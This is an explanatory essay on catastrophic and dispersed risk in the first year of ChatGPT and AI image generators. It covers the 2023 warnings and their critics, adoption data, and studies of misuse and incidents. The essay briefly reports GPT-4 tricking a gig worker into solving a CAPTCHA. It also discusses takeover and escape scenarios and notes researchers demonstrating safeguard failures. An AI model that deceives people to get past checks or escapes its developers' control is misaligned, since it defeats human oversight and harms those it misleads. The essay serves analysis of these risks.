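# Catastrophic and long-tail risk in the first year of ChatGPT and AI image generators

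## The question, and what was feared in 2023

ChatGPT is a chatbot, a program that responds in prose to typed questions and requests. The American company OpenAI put it on the web on 30 November 2022, and by early February 2023 it had more than 100 million users. A few months before ChatGPT, several companies had released image generators, which turn a written description into a picture. These tools gave most people their first direct contact with generative AI, software that produces new text, images or sound. They also set off a public argument about how dangerous the technology is. Some of the best-known researchers and executives in the field warned that it could lead to human extinction. Others replied that the real damage was smaller and already happening.

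The first year, from 30 November 2022 to 30 November 2023, is a natural test period because a new technology reached a very large public in that time and nothing resembling a disaster followed. The conclusions we can draw from this depend on which danger we consider and on what people in 2023 predicted.

### The tools

OpenAI introduced the image generator DALL-E 2 in April 2022. Midjourney, from a small company of the same name, opened to the public that summer, and Stability AI released Stable Diffusion on 22 August. Stability published the model itself, so anyone with a decent graphics card could run it at home and switch off its filters. ChatGPT followed in November. On 14 March 2023 OpenAI introduced GPT-4, a stronger model that accepted images as well as text. Google had announced a competing chatbot, Bard, in February, and Anthropic introduced its own, Claude, on the same day as GPT-4.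 In autumn 2023 OpenAI released DALL-E 3 and built it into ChatGPT, which could then produce both text and images.

A chatbot runs on a language model, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. Developers train it on an enormous amount of text by having it predict the next fragment of a word at each point and adjusting the numbers when the prediction is wrong. To produce text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next fragment, and the software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the step. Further training, based on people's ratings of its answers, makes the model follow instructions and decline some requests. An image generator like Stable Diffusion learns from captioned pictures. Developers add random noise to a picture and train the model to remove it, using the caption as a guide. To make a new picture, the software starts with pure noise and removes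 it step by step, guided by the user's description. Neither procedure checks whether the text is true or whether the person in the picture agreed to appear in it. Goudarzi (2023), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, gave the usual warning that language models often make errors because they predict text from patterns and not from knowledge, and that their confident tone does not indicate accuracy.

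### Two meanings of "long-tail risk"

People sometimes describe the danger of such tools as a long-tail risk, a phrase with two conflicting meanings. One comes from statistics, where the tail of a distribution is the far end that contains rare and extreme values. In this sense, a tail risk is a very unlikely event that would cause very great harm. For example, someone without laboratory training might get enough help from a chatbot to make and release a virus that kills hundreds of thousands of people.

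Retailers use the term "long tail" differently, for the many titles that each sell a few copies and together make up a good share of the business. The AI counterpart is dispersed harm, meaning many separate harms that each affect few people. A schoolboy who uses an image generator to make a nude picture of a classmate can hurt her badly. One such case is not a disaster, but thousands of other boys can do the same in the same month.

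Suppose one danger is a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of an event that kills a million people, and another is a technology that causes a thousand separate deaths every year. Both average a thousand deaths a year. But after twelve months, someone watching for the first danger would have a 99.9% chance of having seen nothing, while someone watching for the second would have a thousand cases to find.

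Whether the first year showed that the technology is dangerous is therefore two questions, one about dispersed harm and one about tail risk, and a reassuring answer to either leaves the other open. Researchers can count dispersed harm using police reports, surveys and court filings, and the main worry is that victims stay silent or that nobody connects the harm to its cause. For tail risk there is usually nothing to count, so the evidence has to come from other sources, such as tests of what the models can do or smaller accidents that share a cause with the large one.

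### How bad is a catastrophe?

"Catastrophe" is just as hard to define. Two definitions in serious use are so far apart that almost everything people call a disaster falls between them.

The low threshold comes from California's Senate Bill 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025 and which took effect on 1 January 2026. *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), by lawyers at the firm Goodwin, calls it the first safety law in the United States for frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models, and notes that Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill the year before. The statute, copied in the online archive AGORA as *California SB 53* (2025), sets the threshold at death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must arise from a single incident, and the model must have given expert-level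 help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or escaped the control of its developer or user. Information that anyone could have found elsewhere in much the same form does not count.

The California definition covers only harm from a "single incident", so it leaves out dispersed harm. If ten thousand users each harmed a different person with the same model, the total would not count as a catastrophe under this law, however bad it was. The definition also sets a low threshold by the standards of tail risk.

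The high definition comes from a forecasting contest, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. Its organisers asked experts on particular dangers and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions, about the risks of the coming century. They defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of all humans within five years. In a world of about eight billion people, that is about 800 million deaths, or sixteen million times the Californian figure. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, wondered whether anything in recorded history would qualify, since the Mongol conquests and the Black Death each killed about a fifth of humanity, but over decades. An attack that killed a million people in a week would be a catastrophe under the Californian definition, but the tournament's would require 800 times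 as many deaths.

The tournament's forecasts closed on 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the median expert gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 9%. For a catastrophe caused by AI, the median AI expert gave 12% by 2100 and 0.35% by 2030, while the median superforecaster gave 2.13% and 0.01%. Practically everyone in the contest expected 2023 to pass without a catastrophe.

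These numbers deserve only moderate trust. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, in which concern about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy* reported that, on the 38 shorter-range questions that had come due by mid-2025, the two groups did about equally well overall and both underestimated AI progress. Accuracy on those questions also does not help to choose between the pessimists and the optimists, because the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reported no correlation between short-run accuracy and beliefs about existential risk.

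### The warnings

Eight days after the release of GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on extreme, large-scale risks from technology, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The letter called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories in the first days, including Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Emad Mostaque, whose company had released Stable Diffusion seven months before. By 5 May the letter had 27,565 signatories.

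The letter is mostly about future AI systems. Two of its four questions, about propaganda flooding information channels and about the automation of jobs, could apply to the tools of 2023. The other two, about nonhuman minds that might "eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us" and about the loss of control over civilisation, clearly do not describe ChatGPT. The remedies are also split roughly between present and future systems. Watermarks that help people tell synthetic pictures from real ones suit existing products, while tracking large pools of computing power is a measure against future models.

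The institute's staff made this plainer nine days later in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). They were not asking anyone to stop using systems already on the market. They called present harms such as discrimination and misinformation "deeply concerning", and gave some examples of trouble with existing AI: researchers had shown in 2022 that a drug-design model could propose toxic weapons instead, GPT-4 had tricked a gig worker into solving a CAPTCHA (a test meant to keep bots out) for it, and a person had died by suicide after conversations with a chatbot. Two of these are demonstrations and the third, though grave, is a single death, so they fall far short of even the Californian threshold. The staff also conceded that most signatories had no part in drafting the letter and that some disagreed with parts of it, so the list of names is weak evidence of what any one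 signer expected.

The second warning was the *Statement on AI Risk*, published on 30 May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit. It is a single sentence that puts "the risk of extinction from AI" beside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. Its signatories included the heads of the leading AI companies (Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic) and two winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour (Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio). The statement gives no date, probability or account of how extinction would happen. Someone who put the chance at 1% this century could sign it, and so could someone who put it at 50% within ten years, so the signatures show that many people were worried but reveal little about what they predicted.

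The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) attributes the danger to "advanced, future AI systems". The center's director, Dan Hendrycks, listed malicious use and misinformation separately, as immediate problems. Individual signatories may have feared worse from the products of the day, but the two appeals and the explanations that came with them do not claim that ChatGPT, GPT-4 or Stable Diffusion would itself cause a disaster.

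### The critics

Within hours, Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, replied on Twitter that "AI bros" were shouting about a monster to draw attention away from data theft, energy use and bias, as Goudarzi reported the same day. Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna later made the case at length in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. They wrote that the real threat consists of wrongful arrests, surveillance, defamation, deepfake pornography and wage theft by automated management software. They also argued that current language models don't understand the text they produce, and that this plausible but unreliable text pollutes the sources people depend on. They did not expect later systems to pose the dangers the signatories feared. They called all-powerful machines a "fantasy" and dismissed the research behind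 the idea as junk science that outsiders couldn't check, because OpenAI would not disclose what it had trained its models on.

Their list is a good catalogue of dispersed harms, but it covers more than the new tools. Wrongful arrests after a bad face match and wage theft through scheduling software have nothing to do with ChatGPT or image generators. The defamation, fake pornography and unreliable text are relevant to the tools' first year.

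In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, an essay for the magazine *Noema*, the AI researchers Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues argued that a superintelligence, a system better than humans at almost any mental task, was extremely unlikely to wipe out humanity on its own initiative. They granted for the sake of argument that one might someday exist. But one species drives another to extinction by competing for resources, hunting it or altering its environment, they argued, and AI was in no position to do any of these. It depends on people for its electricity, chips and repairs. To do without people, it would need fully automated mines, shipping, power stations and factories, and people would see these being built. The essay calls such steps "checkpoints", moments when a hypothetical risk would visibly become more credible and people could still intervene.

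The essay did not rule out catastrophe. Its checkpoints concern a machine that turns on its makers, and they offer much less protection against a person who uses a machine to kill. Richards and colleagues called massive death from the misuse of ordinary, non-superintelligent AI "a real possibility", and they thought flawed systems in charge of nuclear weapons could kill millions by accident. They disagreed with the May statement about extinction and about priorities. The two sides were closer on the tools then in use than the tone of the debate suggests. Both said these tools were already doing harm, and neither said they were about to kill people in very large numbers.

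### The argument from a quiet year

A simpler conclusion was available to anyone who had watched the headlines and then watched nothing terrible happen. Few people put it in print quite so baldly. The nearest thing to it is a remark by the roboticist Rodney Brooks, which Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders passed on in October 2023 in Schneier on Security's *AI Risks*: existential dangers from AI will not be sudden, and there will be time to change course. If Brooks is right, and if the checkpoints work as the *Noema* essay promises, then the absence of any alarm is itself a piece of good news. Written out in steps, the argument runs like this:

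1. Hundreds of millions of people have used chatbots and image generators, for every purpose they could think of, including malicious ones.
2. If the technology could cause a catastrophe, use on that scale would have produced one by now, or at least an unmistakable warning.
3. No catastrophe followed.
4. The risk of catastrophe is therefore remote, or there is none.

Almost all the weight rests on the second step, which people who find the argument persuasive rarely say aloud.

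## How fast the tools spread and what people used them for

The first step of that argument is a claim about exposure, meaning how many people or systems a danger can reach. The claim is roughly true, but "used" covers both someone who asked ChatGPT for a limerick in December 2022 and never came back, and a programmer who keeps it open all day. If a danger turns up once in a billion conversations, a hundred million people who each tried the tool two or three times would probably not reveal it.

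### Counting users

OpenAI published few numbers of its own at first. More than a million people had registered by 5 December 2022, five days after the launch, according to *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at OpenAI, Duke and Harvard that drew on the company's own records. The much-repeated figure of 100 million monthly users in January 2023 came from analysts at the Swiss bank UBS, who used data from Similarweb, a firm that estimates website traffic (Hu, 2023, *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base*, Reuters). The estimate was loose, and *ChatGPT May Be Fastest Growing App of All Time, UBS Says* (Wodecki, 2023) gave the bank's number as 123 million.

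The same data suggest that most of these people used it lightly. About 13 million people visited on an average day in January, so the 100 million users visited on about four days each that month. Engadget's *ChatGPT reportedly reached 100 million users in January* quotes Lloyd Walmsley, one of the UBS analysts, who suspected "an element of people just coming to look". UBS also noted that TikTok took nine months to reach 100 million users and Instagram two and a half years. Those figures came from another tracking firm, Sensor Tower, so the comparison mixes two companies' estimates, but the gap is wide enough that ChatGPT probably did set the record for reaching 100 million users fastest.

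On 6 November 2023, at OpenAI's first developer conference, Sam Altman announced that ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users (Brady, 2023, *ChatGPT hits 100 million weekly users, introduces tailored AI apps*). This is a stronger claim than January's monthly figure, because a person who visits once a month appears in every monthly count but in only about a quarter of the weekly ones. Chatterji and colleagues later confirmed the number from the logs, but warned that they were counting accounts and that some people have more than one. So at the end of the first year, a little over 1% of the world's population was using ChatGPT in a given week. Walmsley's doubt was also partly justified, because the people who signed up earliest sent somewhat fewer messages as 2023 went on, and their use did not start growing again until late 2024.

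Surveys give a better idea of how many people had never used ChatGPT. The Pew Research Center (2023) asked 10,701 US adults about it in March 2023. Pew recruits its panel by drawing home addresses at random, so the results don't depend on who volunteers for online polls. According to infoDOCKET's *Pew Research* (2023), 58% of adults had heard of ChatGPT and 14% had used it. CIO Dive reported that the share who had used it rose to 18% in July 2023 and 23% in February 2024, and that the share of employed adults who had used it for work rose from 8% in March 2023 to 12% in July and 20% the following February. The July figure means that roughly 47 million people had tried ChatGPT in the US, the country where it got the most attention.

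Businesses appeared to adopt AI even more slowly. In September 2023 the US Census Bureau began asking firms whether they had used AI "in producing goods or services" during the previous two weeks. *Tracking Firm Use of AI in Real Time* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2024) put the share at 3.7% that month and 5.4% at the end of February 2024, ranging from 1.4% in construction and agriculture to 18.1% in the information sector. The bureau sends the survey to about 200,000 businesses every two weeks, and roughly 16% respond.

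Pew found that 12% of employed Americans had used ChatGPT for work, but the Census Bureau found that only 3.7% of firms used AI. The figures differ partly because Pew asked about any use since the launch, while the Census Bureau asked only about the last two weeks. The Census question also covers every kind of AI, including older machine learning and voice recognition, but only where it helps make what the firm sells. It doesn't clearly cover an employee who tidies up her emails with ChatGPT, and her boss may not know she does it. When the bureau tested the question, some respondents worked in accounting and didn't know what the technical staff were using. I wouldn't call either number wrong, but the Census figure misses most of the casual use that made 2023 unusual.

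The best available figure for the use of image generators is an August 2023 estimate by Everypixel Journal, an online magazine about AI imagery, that people had made more than 15 billion images with text-to-image tools since the previous year. About 80% of these were attributed to programs built on Stable Diffusion. The magazine based its estimate on totals that companies had released at different times and extrapolated to fill the gaps. The Stable Diffusion figure is the least certain, since no company sees what people make with it at home. The number of users is unknown, because one enthusiast can produce hundreds of images in an evening.

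### Trying it and relying on it

Two surveys each asked the same people several increasingly strict questions, and their results show how much the answer depends on the question. *The unequal adoption of ChatGPT exacerbates existing inequalities among workers* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2024) surveyed 18,000 Danish workers between November 2023 and January 2024, around the end of ChatGPT's first year. It covered 11 occupations, including journalism, software development, teaching and accounting, chosen because ChatGPT could plausibly halve the time some of their tasks take, so its figures are well above those for the whole workforce. *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2024) surveyed about 10,000 working-age Americans a year later, in August and November 2024, and asked about all generative AI.

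| | Danish workers in 11 occupations, winter 2023–24 (ChatGPT) | Americans aged 18 to 64, late 2024 (any generative AI) |
|---|---|---|
| Any use | more than 50% | 39.6% |
| Any use for work | 41% | 26.5% of the employed |
| Recent use for work | 29% in the last two weeks | 22.9% of the employed in the last week |
| Heavier use for work | 16% for a core task in the last two weeks | 9.0% of the employed on every workday of the last week |

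In Denmark the share falls by more than two-thirds between the first row and the last. Only 7% of the workers were paying for a subscription. Among workers who believed that ChatGPT could halve the time a task took them, only about 23% planned to use it for that task in the next two weeks. Many named their employer's restrictions or a lack of training as the obstacle. Humlum and Vestergaard also told a randomly chosen group of workers how much time experts thought ChatGPT would save in their jobs, but the group's behaviour did not change.

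Generative AI use looks smallest when measured in working hours. Bick and colleagues asked the American workers on how many days they had used generative AI and for how long on each of those days. About a third of users spent an hour or more on it on the days they used it, nearly half spent 15 to 59 minutes, and the rest spent less. Combining these answers with the hours people worked, they estimated that generative AI assisted between 1% and 5% of all working hours in the United States in late 2024, even though more than a quarter of workers used it. That share of hours was presumably lower at the end of 2023.

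The same survey is the source of the claim that generative AI spread faster than the personal computer or the internet. Bick and colleagues copied the wording of questions the US government had asked households about computers from 1984 onwards. They counted years from the first mass-market product: the IBM PC in 1981, the commercial internet in 1995 and ChatGPT in 2022. Generative AI had reached 39% of working-age adults after two years. The internet had reached about 20% of people after two years, and computers had reached 20% after three.

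In the comparison with computers, where the data separate use at work from use elsewhere, generative AI's lead comes entirely from use outside work. Adoption at work was about the same, at 27% for generative AI after two years and 25% for computers after three. Outside work, the figures were 34% for generative AI and 5% for computers. The economists point to cost as one likely reason. A household that used a computer in 1984 had bought an expensive machine, while a person can use ChatGPT free on a phone they already own. Answering "yes" to a survey question about use therefore indicated more commitment in 1984 than in 2024. The starting dates are also debatable, though moving the computer's back to 1977, when the Apple II came out, would only make computer adoption look slower. Generative AI's speed record is for first use, which is weaker evidence of how soon people came to depend on it.

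### What people asked for

The most detailed breakdown of what people do with ChatGPT uses data from after its first year. Chatterji and colleagues sampled one message from each of about 1.1 million conversations held between May 2024 and June 2025, and had a language model sort them into categories so that no person had to read them. They checked the model's sorting against human judgements on a public set of conversations.

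Most ChatGPT use was mundane. Between July 2024 and July 2025, practical guidance, including tutoring, how-to advice and fitness plans, made up about 29% of messages. Writing fell from 36% to 24% over the same period, while requests for information rose from 14% to 24%. About two-thirds of the writing requests were to edit, summarise or translate text the user supplied. Computer programming made up only 4.2% of messages. The share of messages unrelated to paid work rose from 53% in June 2024 to 73% a year later.

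These shares can't be assumed to hold for 2023, because the early users were different. In the first months, about 80% of active users whose names are typical of one sex had masculine names, and by June 2025 that had fallen to 48%. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), which shares its main title with the OpenAI study, does include conversations from the first year. They come from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, and the sample leans young and includes many students. Personal matters made up 55% to 64% of conversations in each country, and that share had grown in all four since mid-2023. In Brazil, work and non-work conversations were almost evenly split in early 2023, before the non-work share rose to around 80%. This fits a pattern in which people first used ChatGPT fairly heavily for work and then increasingly for other things.

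The OpenAI data show what ordinary adults do, but they can't be used to measure how many people tried to do harm. The economists excluded minors, people who had opted out of sharing their chats, deleted conversations, and accounts that OpenAI had banned. The sample therefore omits anyone who planned a fraud and then deleted the chat, as well as anyone the company caught and banned. There is also no topic category for misuse.

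The other limit is that a small percentage of an enormous total is still a lot. Only 1.9% of messages were about relationships and personal reflection, which the economists call fairly small, but at the June 2025 rate of 2.6 billion messages a day, that is about 50 million messages daily. A later section covers what happened to some of the people who confided in chatbots. A use that made up one message in a million would not show up in any chart, but it would still account for 2,600 messages a day.

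### Schoolwork

Young people stand out in all of these data. Adults under 26 sent nearly half of the messages from adults. David Deming, one of the economists, told the Harvard Gazette (2025) that he had expected them to be heavier users but was surprised by the scale. About 10% of messages were requests for tutoring or teaching, a figure that excludes users under 18.

ChatGPT affected schools most directly because it could do a pupil's main task, writing an essay, whereas drafting an advertisement is only part of a marketing manager's job. Teachers saw this at once. New York City's public schools blocked ChatGPT on their networks and devices in January 2023, then reversed the decision in May. Fewer pupils were using it than the alarm suggested. In autumn 2023, 13% of Americans aged 13 to 17 told Pew they had used ChatGPT for schoolwork. A year later, 26% said they had.

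*Cheating in the age of generative AI* (2024), by Victor Lee, Denise Pope and colleagues at Stanford, compared surveys of American high-school students from before and after the release of ChatGPT. Before the release, some 60% to 70% of students admitted to at least one form of cheating in the previous month, such as copying a classmate's homework. In 2023 the figure was about the same or slightly lower.

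This is decent evidence against a sudden wave of cheating, but weaker evidence that nothing changed. The answers are self-reported, the comparison rests on a few schools, and the 2023 surveys took place when few teenagers had tried ChatGPT. The measure also doesn't capture how much each student cheats. A student who used to copy from a friend once a month and now has ChatGPT write every essay counts as one cheater in both years.

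Chatbots could also harm pupils' learning, a less obvious risk than cheating. Hamsa Bastani, Osbert Bastani and colleagues tested this in autumn 2023 with nearly a thousand pupils at a high school in Turkey, and reported the experiment in *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* (2024). In each of four 90-minute mathematics sessions, a teacher went over a topic, the pupils practised on problems, and then they sat a test without notes or computers. The researchers randomly assigned classes to one of three conditions for the practice part. One group had only its textbook and notes. Another had a plain chat program running on GPT-4, much like ChatGPT. The third had a tutoring version, which the researchers gave correct solutions and teacher-written hints, and instructed to guide pupils without giving away the answer.

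During practice, pupils with the plain version scored 48% higher than those with the textbook, and pupils with the tutor scored 127% higher. On the test, which pupils took without AI, those who had used the plain version scored 17% lower than those who had never had AI. The tutor group did about as well as the textbook group, so the hints prevented the damage, but the gains in practice did not carry over to the test.

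The likely reason is that pupils used the plain version as a crutch. Many asked it for the answer, and it got the problems right only about half the time. Pupils who used the plain version did not think they had learned less.

That last finding makes the experiment relevant beyond mathematics lessons. If the result holds generally, the harm is spread across many children who don't notice it, and no police report or news story would record it. Detecting it required a test and a control group. The result may not hold generally, since it comes from one school and one subject. The tests also came directly after the practice, so they measured what pupils learned in an hour and a half, not what a year of such habits would do. The tutor's results also suggest that much depends on the tool's design rather than on the use of AI itself, but the plain version was most like what teenagers had at home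 in 2023.

### The figures by late 2026

Every count has since grown several times over. Chatterji and colleagues report that ChatGPT had more than 700 million weekly users by the end of July 2025, about seven times as many as in November 2023. A Pew survey summarised by The Next Web (2026) found that 44% of US adults had used ChatGPT by February 2026, and 49% used some AI chatbot. *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2025) found that 54.6% of Americans aged 18 to 64 used some form of generative AI.

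In January and February 2026, 43% of Americans said they used AI at work, and AI use took up 5.2% of all working hours, according to economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis cited by TechInformed. That share of working hours is just above the 1% to 5% range for late 2024. At least a fifth of workers use AI in more than 80% of occupations, according to the St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), but the share of workers using it reaches half in only 40% of occupations and in fewer than 3% of job tasks.

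The business figures are harder to compare over time because the Census Bureau changed its question. Under the original wording, the share of firms using AI rose from 4.6% at the start of 2024 to 10% by September 2025, according to the economist Nathan Goldschlag. The newer question covers AI use in any part of the business, including the customer-service chatbots and marketing tools that the old one tended to miss. A summary by Big Ideas for Small Business put the share under the new wording at between 17% and 20%, and the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (August 2026), reported that it was still rising, to around 22%. The increase from 3.7% in September 2023 therefore reflects both real growth and the change in wording.

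The number of messages is the best measure of how often something could have gone wrong, and the first year looks smallest by this measure. OpenAI's economists give daily totals of 451 million messages for June 2024 and 2.6 billion for June 2025. If every day of the first year had been as busy as a day in June 2024, which is surely an overestimate, people would have sent about 165 billion messages that year. At the June 2025 rate, they sent that many in nine weeks.

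## Which harms were recorded in the first year

By the generous estimate above, ChatGPT alone handled up to 165 billion messages in its first year. The public record of harm from that year contains a few hundred cases. Nearly all began as news stories, which researchers and volunteers later collected and sorted. None were found by reading the messages, so the record is a fairly good guide to what kinds of harm occurred but a poor one to how often they did.

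### Deliberate misuse

*Generative AI Misuse* (Marchal, Xu and colleagues, 2024) is the fullest account of how people misused these tools during the year. It analysed 191 cases from media reports published between January 2023 and March 2024, about three months past the end of the first year. The research came from staff at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and Jigsaw, a Google unit that works on online threats. Google sells chatbots and image generators, but the results do not make the industry look good.

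The researchers used a proprietary monitoring tool to scan millions of news sites, blogs and social media posts for signs of abuse. They also searched by hand, pairing words like "deepfake" or "Midjourney" with words like "harass" or "fake". After removing duplicates and irrelevant stories, two of them read each report independently, noted the tactics involved and discussed any disagreements. Where a report gave enough detail, they also noted the culprit's goal, which they admit was sometimes an educated guess. They counted only deliberate acts that might cause harm, so the study excludes chatbots' own mistakes.

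In nearly nine in ten cases, people misused the tools' ordinary abilities. In the rest, someone attacked the AI system itself, and almost all of those attackers were researchers looking for weaknesses. The only two attacks Marchal and colleagues found outside research were a program that lets artists corrupt their pictures so that models trained on them malfunction, and a chatbot with its restrictions removed.

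The most common tactic was impersonating real people. Half of these cases used cloned voices, and most of the rest used fake video. The next most common tactics were mass-producing content, inventing online personas and fabricating evidence. The table shows what people were trying to achieve.

| Goal | Entries | Share | Typical case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shaping public opinion | 66 | 26.5% | Fake audio of a politician |
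| Profit | 51 | 20.5% | Mass-produced books and articles |
| Scams and fraud | 45 | 18.1% | A celebrity's face in a bogus investment advert |
| Research | 37 | 14.9% | A demonstration that a safeguard fails |
| Harassment | 16 | 6.4% | Fake nude pictures of a classmate |
| Reach | 9 | 3.6% | A dead person's voice in a campaign message |
| Terrorism and extremism | 4 | 1.6% | Invented online personas |
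| Cyberattacks | 3 | 1.2% | Automated or tailored attacks |
| Other or unclear | 18 | 7.2% | Parody, hate, child abuse |

The entries add up to 249 because each one pairs a tactic with a goal, so a case with two tactics appears twice. Marchal and colleagues describe the percentages as shares of cases, which isn't quite right, but a recount would probably give the same ranking.

Later sections cover political fakes and sexual images. Most of the fraud used old methods. Swindlers have long telephoned people and pretended to be a relative in trouble, and a cloned voice makes this more convincing. Others sent better-written phishing emails, which trick people into handing over money or passwords. In early 2024 a finance worker transferred $25 million after a video call on which several of his colleagues were AI-generated fakes. That is a large loss for a single fraud, but it is a fortieth of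 the $1 billion in California's definition of a catastrophe.

Some of the misuse did not clearly break any rule. In August 2023, TikTok users used AI to make dead or missing children appear to narrate what had happened to them. Small businesses and individuals published large numbers of AI-written travel guides on Amazon, and an author who had written a book on a rare subject found a ChatGPT-written imitation of it on sale. Other misuse was openly vicious. In one case, someone cloned voice actors' voices and used them to read out the actors' home addresses.

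Most of these harms took very little technical skill to cause. Marchal and colleagues concluded that generative AI had mainly made familiar tricks cheaper and available to more people. This is what one would expect of dispersed harm, and it fits the critics' account of 2023 better than the signatories'.

The dangers that dominated the debate about catastrophe hardly appear on the list. Only three entries have a cyberattack as their goal. The four entries under terrorism involve fake personas and mass-produced content, and no goal on the list concerns a biological or chemical weapon. Perhaps few people tried such things, but the method would also have missed many who did. Journalists hear about a fake video of a politician because it has to be seen to work, but a hacker who uses a chatbot to disguise malicious code tries to stay hidden, and the company he breaks into may also prefer to keep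 the attack quiet. Marchal and colleagues give this example of what their data may underrepresent.

There is some evidence that the gap was real. In early 2024 Microsoft and OpenAI disclosed that state-backed hackers from North Korea, Iran, Russia and China had misused ChatGPT for phishing and similar deceptions. Outsiders learned of this misuse because the companies chose to disclose it. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025), a study for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, cites the disclosure as an example of misuse.

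### Who suffered

A second study, from Carnegie Mellon University, covers accidents as well as misuse. In *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) analysed 499 incidents involving generative AI from two public collections, the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC. For each incident, they recorded who suffered, what the harm was and what had gone wrong. The incidents run from 2019 into 2024, so they cover more than the first year.

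In most of the incidents, the person harmed had not been using the tool. The largest category, which Li and colleagues call harm to autonomy, consists largely of impersonation and affected someone other than the user in all but one case. This is because something went wrong in how a person used the system in 301 of the 499 incidents, and in 198 of those the person meant to do harm. For example, a man who clones the voice of a pensioner's grandson harms a pensioner who has never used the software.

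Velázquez and colleagues had found the opposite for AI in general. In their analysis of 639 incidents, which Li and colleagues discuss, the vast majority harmed the person dealing directly with the system. Some of the difference may come from method, since Velázquez and colleagues used a language model to sort incidents and Li and colleagues sorted theirs by hand. But generative AI does seem different in kind, because users can use what it produces against other people.

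This weakens the argument that a quiet year means the risk is low. If the victims are mostly people who don't use these tools, we can't judge the harm from the good experience of the hundred million people who use ChatGPT every week. Harm to other people also does little to put users off. Drivers stop buying a make of car that keeps breaking down, but a swindler with a good voice cloner has no such reason to stop using it.

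Other victims were people who had to deal with the output as part of their work. Several magazines received so many poor machine-written stories that their editors closed online submissions, though no single story did any damage. Li and colleagues had to add a new category to their list for this kind of harm, "overburdening ecosystems".

Li and colleagues found 56 incidents of hallucination, in which a model states something false as fact. This was the failure that most often harmed the users themselves. The best-known example from 2023 is *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger's injury claim against an airline. His lawyers filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had made up, and in June a federal judge in New York ordered the two lawyers and their firm to pay $5,000. Li and colleagues point out that such a case requires both that the model invents a precedent and that the lawyer doesn't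 check it. In December 2023 Michael Cohen, Donald Trump's former lawyer, admitted that one of his own filings included cases invented by Google's Bard. A Canadian lawyer who did much the same in a divorce case said she hadn't realised ChatGPT could invent things.

In spring 2023, Samsung employees pasted confidential material, including source code, into ChatGPT to get help with their work, and the company then banned the tool on its devices. Marchal and colleagues list the leak under compromised privacy, among the attacks on AI systems, although it did not involve an attack.

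### The count by year

The most-quoted annual figures come from the AI Incident Database, one of the two collections that Li and colleagues used. Editors at the nonprofit project, launched in November 2020, review reports of cases where an AI system caused harm or nearly did. Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) publishes the database's yearly totals in its AI Index. The totals cover every kind of AI, so they include self-driving cars hitting pedestrians as well as cloned voices.

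*Responsible AI* (Reuel, 2024), the Index chapter on such harms, reported 123 incidents for 2023, up 32.3% from the year before, which implies about 93 in 2022. The next edition's chapter, also titled *Responsible AI* (Reuel, 2025), reported 233 for 2024, up 56.4%, which implies about 149 in 2023. The 2023 count was higher because the editors had added about 26 incidents from that year after the first figure came out. The latest full-year count, in Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026), is 362 for 2025, nearly four times the 2022 figure.

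These totals depend heavily on how incidents are counted. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that automatically collects incidents from news in many languages. It logged 435 in January 2026, more than the Incident Database's editors accepted for the whole of 2025.

Hoffmann used the same database to study how AI systems cause harm. She first identified six routes to harm by closely reading more than 200 incidents. The three intentional routes are building systems to do harm, misusing systems built for something else, and attacking AI systems. The three unintentional routes are failures by the AI, failures by the people supervising it, and damage from a system that works as designed but is harmful where it is used. Her example of the last is a Starbucks scheduling program that matched shifts to predicted customer numbers and left employees with working hours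 that changed constantly and at short notice.

Hoffmann then tested the scheme on a random sample of 200 incidents. AI failure was the most common route to harm, accounting for 89 of them. Li and colleagues found malicious use to be the most common, but her sample covers everything that people call AI, including face recognition and search engines.

Hoffmann concludes that the risk of harm has so far correlated only weakly with a model's capability, a finding CSET puts near the top of its summary. Nudification apps and shift planners, for example, have hurt people without being powerful systems. This is a persuasive argument against rules that look only at the largest models, but it is weaker as a claim about danger in general. Hoffmann argues from examples and gives no correlation coefficient. Calculating one would be hard because outsiders often can't tell which model was involved. In 48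 of her 200 incidents, she couldn't establish whether someone had misused an ordinary model or built one for the purpose. A tally of incidents also gives a botched work schedule the same weight as a $25 million fraud, so it would not change if more capable models made the worst events worse without making incidents more frequent.

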